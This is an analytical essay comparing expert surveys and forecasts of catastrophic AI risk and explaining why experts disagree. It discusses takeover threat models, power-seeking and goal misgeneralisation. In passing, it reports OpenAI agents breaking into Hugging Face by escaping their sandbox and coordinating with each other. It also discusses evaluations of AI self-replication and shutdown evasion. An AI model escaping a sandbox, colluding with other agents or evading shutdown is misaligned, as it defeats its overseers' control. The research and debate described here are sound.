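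The point about privileged knowledge is strong, and Grace accepts much of it when she calls the estimates rough guesses. The complaint about fixing the subject holds for any single question, although AI Impacts also asks how much concern a list of other scenarios deserves. The argument about uncertainty is weaker, because individual answers to the AI Impacts survey varied enormously, and that variation disappears only when someone quotes the median alone. An open question about "one thing" also hides uncertainty, because respondents cannot say how worried they are or what they would rank second.

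O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude more than their survey supports. They write that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. That is consistent with how researchers ranked their worries, and with the finding that 87% think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. It fits less well with the 51% who think AGI is inevitable. A researcher who expects AGI in thirty years may still rank today's fake videos as the greater worry.

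### Rating 24 risks separately

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the single scenario in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by asking for probabilities on 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

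The participants were specialists in AI risk with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They did not need to have trained a model, and only nine reported working at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team tracked, 163 completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

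For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current activities but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

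Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, and power centralization was at 18.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12% each, while power centralization and inequality with unemployment were at 11% each. Misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

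"Catastrophic" has an unusually wide meaning here. It covers any outcome that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something intangible, such as a global loss of privacy or the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. Readers who assume that every catastrophe means a million deaths will misread many of the study's figures. False information, for example, got 12.8%, but it seems much more likely to cost $100 billion in five years than to kill a million people.

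You also can't combine the 18 risks as if they were independent. If they were, and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. They also describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The team's public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful. It argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. That may be true of a measured 10%, but the 10% here is a panel's average guess on a scale that mixes deaths, money and rights.

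### What the panel agreed on

Saeri and colleagues set a strict test for consensus. On a five-point scale, at least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60% (the supplement gives more than 50%) had to fall exactly on it. They applied the test to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, but not to ratings of severity.

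Many of the vulnerability and responsibility ratings met the test for agreement. For most of the risks, the experts agreed that AI users and affected members of the public are highly or extremely vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI have a high or primary responsibility to act. They also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high responsibility. Agreement was most common at the ends of the scale. Among pairs of actor and risk, 81% of those with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" met the test, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

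Each expert rated severity with a spread of probabilities instead of a single rating, so Saeri and colleagues considered the usual consensus tests unsuitable. That is reasonable, but it means the study's best-known numbers are averages over people who disagreed. According to the paper, the experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. The panel therefore came closer to agreement on who should act than on the probability of catastrophe.

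It is harder to tell how the panel reached this agreement. In the later rounds, participants saw charts of the earlier ratings and other experts' anonymous comments, with their own previous answers already filled in. The paper gives the final ratings but not how far answers moved between September and November. The experts may have agreed about developers' responsibility from the start, or some may have moved toward the majority after seeing its ratings. This matters for Miller's proposed test because agreement that comes from conformity is poor evidence. The data are public, so other researchers could look into it.

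The panel also answered a question much like UCL's, in which all 272 experts could pick the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, though only 26.8% chose it, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). The ranking by severity was different. For example, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since everyone picked concerns from the whole list but rated severity only in their own areas. Even so, the concerns people name first are evidently a poor guide to the severity they would assign.

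### From fifty deaths to a tenth of humanity

The size of the disaster in the question can change the answer even more than the choice of experts, as forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) show. *Introducing LEAP*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The 277 experts in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers at think tanks. The panel probably has a smaller share of people who chose their careers because of AI risk than the Delphi study had.

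The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Each figure is a median probability, not the share of the group who think the event will happen. Such results are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute itself had to revise its account of an earlier question, which it had framed as a prediction about other people's judgments, after readers pointed out a mistake.

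Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Fifty deaths is roughly the toll of a bad railway accident, so someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology could easily put the probability at 70%.

The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. That would now be over 800 million people. It asked for forecasts under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities were:

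| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panel therefore gave a median answer of 62% to one question about harm from AI by 2050, and 1% or 5% to another, depending on how fast AI progresses. The institute says that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, although both probabilities are tiny.

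According to the written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before a catastrophe. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

LEAP also partly addresses the UCL team's complaint that probabilities mask uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts in the panel's earlier forecasts, and found that each accounted for about half of the total variation. If this also holds for questions about catastrophe, experts would remain very uncertain even if debate brought them all to the same view.

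### Fifty-nine safety leaders

The highest estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe come from people who work on preventing it. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked attendees how likely they thought human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and half lay between 14% and 50%. Nine of the 59 respondents gave at least 70%.

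The question did not restrict the cause to AI, so the answers are not quite p(doom) figures, though most respondents presumably had AI in mind. They also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One would not count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer exist. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

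People rarely become leaders in preventing existential catastrophe unless they already think one is fairly likely. Those who expect AGI to be far away, or who work on present harms such as discrimination, would have had little reason to attend. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and some safety researchers objected that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle. One guessed that this circle represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. An organiser accepted that the group leaned toward a shared outlook. The published results also include only attendees who agreed to share their answers. The 25% figure is a useful record of what influential people in AI safety believe, but it is almost no evidence of what experts in general believe.

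The group disagreed more than you might expect after so much selection. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines would account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

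Forty-three of the 59 leaders wanted their community to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 leaned slightly toward putting fewer resources into takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about where extra effort should go, so this doesn't mean that they consider misaligned AI harmless. A danger can be very serious and already have much of the field's attention.

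### Which results conflict

| Who answered | Question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,718 AI researchers, UCL survey, 2024 | The one thing that worries them most about AI | None given | Existential risk in 3.4% of answers |
| 272 AI risk specialists, Delphi study, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, for each of 24 risks | To 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks; above 10% for 5 with mitigations |
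| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | To 2050 | Median 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Same event | To 2050 | Median 70% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | To 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
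| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a probability of 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The combination is still odd, because a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 800 million lives, more than almost anyone fears from misinformation. Either people don't rank their worries by expected deaths, or many of those who answer 10% aren't very confident in that figure.

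The Delphi and LEAP figures for 2030 are closer than they look because the panels defined catastrophe differently. LEAP's experts gave at most a 1% chance to an event that kills over 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's threshold was a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. The panels still seem to conflict when LEAP's threshold is lowered to an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031. Combined with their 62% for the event, that makes roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave more than 20% to each of two single risks by 2030, despite its higher threshold for deaths.

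Some of this gap may come from intangible harms, which only the Delphi scale includes, and from losses that build up gradually. The Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI for 2025. Five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion without any single event large enough for LEAP's question, though only the losses due to AI should count. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few high answers can raise. Any remaining gap probably reflects a real difference between people who specialise in AI risk and a broader panel.

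The safety leaders and AI Impacts' respondents disagree more clearly, because their questions describe almost the same outcome. The leaders' question covers every cause, which should raise the answers, but it stops at 2100, which should lower them. At least half of the leaders gave a probability of 25% or more, compared with 26% of AI Impacts' respondents. Wording may explain part of that gap, but how the leaders came to be in the sample is a more obvious explanation. The two groups still overlap, since about a quarter of the leaders gave 14% or less, which is close to a typical AI researcher's answer.

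## Why experts disagree and whether debate brings them closer

How people came to be in a sample doesn't explain why individual experts disagree. Some may expect AI to improve faster than others do, or expect capable systems to be harder to control. Some know the arguments about catastrophe better than others. They may also start from different assumptions about novel claims, or have different values and interests.

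These explanations lead to different predictions about debate. If sceptics disagree only because they haven't come across the arguments, some reading should bring their views closer to those of the people who worry. If the two sides disagree about what makes an argument good, they could talk for months without changing their views.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

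Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Those who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. He contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view, that advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

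Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but his evidence is a set of correlations between statements, and the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views. The average ratings for "tools without goals" and "overstated" were both close to the midpoint of the scale. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

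Field also asked how well people knew four concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract says 21% "had heard of" it, which doesn't match the results.) Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this concept, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

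The difference depends on very few people. Roughly 26 respondents knew scalable oversight, so the 15% who agreed were about four people. If all ten safety researchers were among the 26 and none of the ten agreed, the figure for everyone else who knew the concept would be about 25%. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

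Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. Learning the arguments would then make people concerned, but concern could equally lead people to learn the arguments, since someone who worries about AI will read more about it than someone who finds the idea silly. A person's job could also cause both the concern and the familiarity with the arguments. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which is ambiguous in the same way. The safety researchers in Field's survey were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts than the other respondents, so a sceptic could use his reasoning to argue that alarm comes from not knowing enough engineering.

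An experiment can separate these readings, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that learning causes concern, because each text took under five minutes to read and only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text. A proper test would need people who disagree to spend weeks on each other's arguments.

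### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried something close to this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in AI and other dangers made forecasts, discussed them together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group persuaded the other much about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

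The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters did to every other cause of extinction in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. The gap was much wider for AI, but some of the disagreement evidently has nothing to do with AI.

The tournament's short-run forecasts do little to show which group to believe, because the two groups often agreed about the near future. One exception was when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters put at 2035 and experts at 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts predicted and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did. This counts against the superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI improves, but it is only one question, and someone can underestimate progress in mathematics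 without underestimating the risk of extinction.

One objection to the results is that participants may have known too little about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that many hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before, and probably couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

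### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to answer such objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. They recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

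The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

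The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population under a million, or its annual output under $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Their question is narrower than the one in AI Impacts' surveys, because a future in which AI systems permanently rule a large human population would not count.

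| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
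| Extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap between concerned participants and sceptics on the main question shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, and most of that change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three cited the policy response to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species survived the arrival of humans. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Their median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

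The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the original gap can't show how far apart experts are in general. The lack of movement is more informative. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so it is hard to argue that these sceptics hadn't understood the case for concern. The institute's results also show where each person started and finished, which the published results of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues do not.

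However, the sceptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament and finished with estimates below 1%, so the group probably excluded anyone the arguments easily persuade. The experiment shows that people can know the arguments well and still reject them. A machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might respond differently.

### Capability and control

Differing expectations of how powerful AI will become seem to explain only part of why experts disagree about its risks. Field found that safety researchers were more inclined than academics or industry staff to think that existing methods can produce AGI, and much less inclined to call AGI too distant to worry about. But Rosenberg's two groups gave nearly the same probability to AI that outperforms people at almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Some sceptics also accept much earlier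 dates. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already be here, but he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), that he would rank the existential risk "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow".

The groups differed about what would follow. The sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones and that power over the world depends on both. They gave a median probability of 20% that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. These differences help explain why the concerned group put the year AI becomes the dominant force at 2045 and the sceptics put it at 2450.

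The groups' forecasts look closer over a thousand years, which 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called one of the study's striking results. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of a very bad outcome before 2100 and almost no chance of one afterwards. The sceptics gave 7.6% for the years before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the millennium. (These are medians of separate answers, so they need not add up to the 30% in the table.) But the apparent agreement is about much more than extinction, since very bad outcomes also include a halving of the population or a collapse in how people rate their own lives. Nor has anyone tested forecasting skill over anything close to a thousand years.

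Disagreement about control goes deeper. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the leading argument for concern, which he takes from Joe Carlsmith. It has six steps:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people.
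5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but denies that this shows the agent would pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument therefore works only if AI systems care so little about anything else that they would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

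People who worry about misalignment point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. In one case, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys, and it learned to seek keys instead. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that a modern language model understands instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

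A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what an agent will do in the middle of a long task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why doing so is wrong. But they were looking for help with a test, which is very far from seeking permanent control over humanity. Thorstad is right that the argument for catastrophe needs a further step, and so far the evidence for that step is mostly theoretical.

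### Starting assumptions

One of the main disagreements in the adversarial collaboration was how much weight to give theoretical arguments. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered sudden extinction unlikely without strong evidence for it. The concerned group started from the example of humans, whose arrival as a more intelligent species drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. They concluded that humanity's prospects are poor once AI is far more capable than people. Both are reasonable generalisations from history, but neither shows which one applies to AI.

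The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, because every step has to hold. If you give each of Carlsmith's six steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of catastrophe is 26%. If you give each a one-in-three chance, it is 0.14%. These happen to be very close to the forecasts of the concerned and sceptical groups. So people who disagree only moderately about each step can make forecasts that differ by a factor of almost 200, and a debate that slightly shifts their view of one step will barely narrow the gap.

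One concerned participant answered that "non-extinction looks conjunctive" as well. On this view, laboratories must be careful, researchers must solve alignment and governments must coordinate, all for humanity to survive, and if each of these is unlikely then survival is too. You can't choose between the two descriptions by calculation alone, because the choice depends on whether you expect disaster or safety if nobody takes special action. That is roughly what the two groups disagreed about before the debate.

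### Values and interests

Values more clearly affect what people want to do about a risk than how likely they think it is. One sceptic in the collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. People can also agree on the probability but want different policies. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) argues that AI is more likely to help save humanity than destroy it, for example by designing vaccines against new viruses, so holding it back could cost lives. A reader who accepts this might oppose a slowdown at a level of risk that would lead the sceptic to support one.

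Group loyalty may also influence whom people believe. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause brought out an "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned with AI's existing harms and those most concerned with possible future ones. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as a possible reason their groups hardly changed their views, but they couldn't measure it in their study. There is also little evidence on whether commercial interest affects experts' views. Field's industry respondents agreed slightly more than the academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (average ratings of 3.57 and 3.27), but only about 18 respondents were from industry.

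Some critics reject the argument over probabilities. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) says the real objection to the warnings is about framing, because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and journalists assume that whoever builds the technology knows best what it will do. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists should take this criticism seriously when they choose whom to interview, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a danger can be real even if the people describing it benefit from the attention.

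### Pinker and Alexander

Many of these disagreements came up in September 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and explained his doubts in an open letter in Quillette. Alexander replied on his blog.

Pinker argues that people who predict catastrophe treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only by observation and experiment. He also argues that doomsday scenarios are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. His example is the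 "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He says people could build an AI that clever without giving it one goal to pursue regardless of the consequences.

Alexander says he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still, and he sees no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Psychologists have found similar general factors in people, rats and primates. He accepts that AI is better at some things than others, but argues that if it keeps improving, it will eventually pass people even at its weakest skills. He also argues that a vague word can still be useful, citing a joke paper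 which claimed that machines could never be bigger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Alexander is more convincing than Pinker about whether AI will keep getting more capable. He reminds Pinker that in 2022, when language models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two, he predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Pinker now concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become. Still, a general factor in test scores shows only that abilities on tested tasks improve together. It doesn't show how quickly an AI could learn something that takes a two-year drug trial to find out. Pinker's point about the need for experiments is a good reason to doubt that a system would become overwhelmingly powerful within days, but not to doubt that it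 could eventually surpass people.

Pinker's distinction between intelligence and dominance is stronger, and his mistakes about language models don't weaken it. You can accept everything Alexander says about GPT-9 and still not know what goals it will have. People who worry about AI usually answer with instrumental convergence, which returns to Thorstad's question about how far an agent would go for power. Pinker also objects more generally to this kind of reasoning. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced remarks in which he described it as a chain of abstract steps that adds "one dubious assumption after another", without reference to psychology, biology or the history of technology. The sceptical forecasters had made the same objection.

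Pinker and Alexander agree more than the challenge to a debate suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and he says he didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release their products. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and he wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Both could support independent oversight. Their disagreement about extinction matters most when deciding whether to slow AI development.

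### What would change their minds

Rosenberg's participants tried to find events before 2030 that would move them. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. For each one, participants gave the chance that it would happen and their probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The medians for some of the most revealing questions were:

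| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
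| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

Some of these answers are unreliable. On a ten-minute version of the question about deadly events, the concerned group's median risk was 37% instead of 17%, so the same kind of disaster raised their estimate in one version and lowered it in the other. Small updates are also unavoidable for the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because their estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold in future.

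The question about replication and shutdown did most to bring the two sides together. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group will find all three abilities. Take two participants whom the report calls Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake hardly moves, so they end up about 30 points apart. If evaluators don't, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap falls to about 19. Combining their views gives the finding a 22% chance, so they should expect to be about 21.7 points apart in 2030, one point closer than they started. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

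In the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents escaped their sandbox and coordinated with each other, but this doesn't show that models can copy themselves, gather resources and survive attempts to switch them off in the wild. Later tests could show that they can, or could keep failing to find this ability as models improve. Evidence can also settle how fast capabilities advance, whether robots catch up with software, and whether more capable models pursue unintended goals more often or less often. Some of these questions may take decades to answer.

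Other observable events wouldn't settle the argument, because people disagree about what they would mean. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four wouldn't change their minds. Some would see such growth as a sign that people can control very powerful AI, and others would see it as a sign that dangerous AI is close.

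Trust causes a similar problem. Each group's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's estimate would fall to 6% if leading alignment researchers became much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change theirs. The median sceptic also wouldn't change their estimate if alignment were solved in theory, since theory hadn't convinced them of the problem. Even if evaluators confirmed all three dangerous abilities, the sceptics' median would be 1% and the concerned group's would still be 25%. Further tests could narrow that gap, but much of it comes from how much each side trusts arguments about something nobody has yet observed.

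## Why there is no agreed measure of AI risk

Any measure of risk needs a defined event, a period, a set of conditions, a probability and a scale of harm, and AI researchers haven't agreed on any of these. People who argue about road safety can start from the same number. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year out of about eight billion, which makes the average yearly risk around 0.01%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;*. That probability is for death in a road crash, over one year, with today's roads, cars and laws, and the harm is measured in lives.

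### Estimates with parts missing

All of these estimates were in the news in September 2026:

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | "Within the next decade" | Over 10% |
| Jacob Coxon, former Anthropic researcher | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None ("could") |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A swarm of AI systems is able to compromise the whole internet | 6–12 months | None ("could") |
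| Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom" | None | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems make the forecasts | AI kills about a billion people | By 2030; by 2050 | Under 0.5%; under 5% |

The figures from Hubinger, Hinton and AIRO appear in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). Coxon's warning appears in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times), and Amodei's appears on the Greek news site Newsbeast.

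Coxon and Amodei gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with both 1% and 60%. Amodei was also talking about what AI systems will be able to do, and a swarm that is able to take over the internet might never try.

"Doom" has no fixed meaning either. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) uses p(doom) to mean the probability of human extinction. Newsbeast uses it to mean the probability that AI escapes human control and causes disasters, such as a collapse of the world's financial system, which nearly everyone might survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between extinction, permanent disempowerment, and an irreversible collapse of civilisation, after which people may survive but can never rebuild a viable future.

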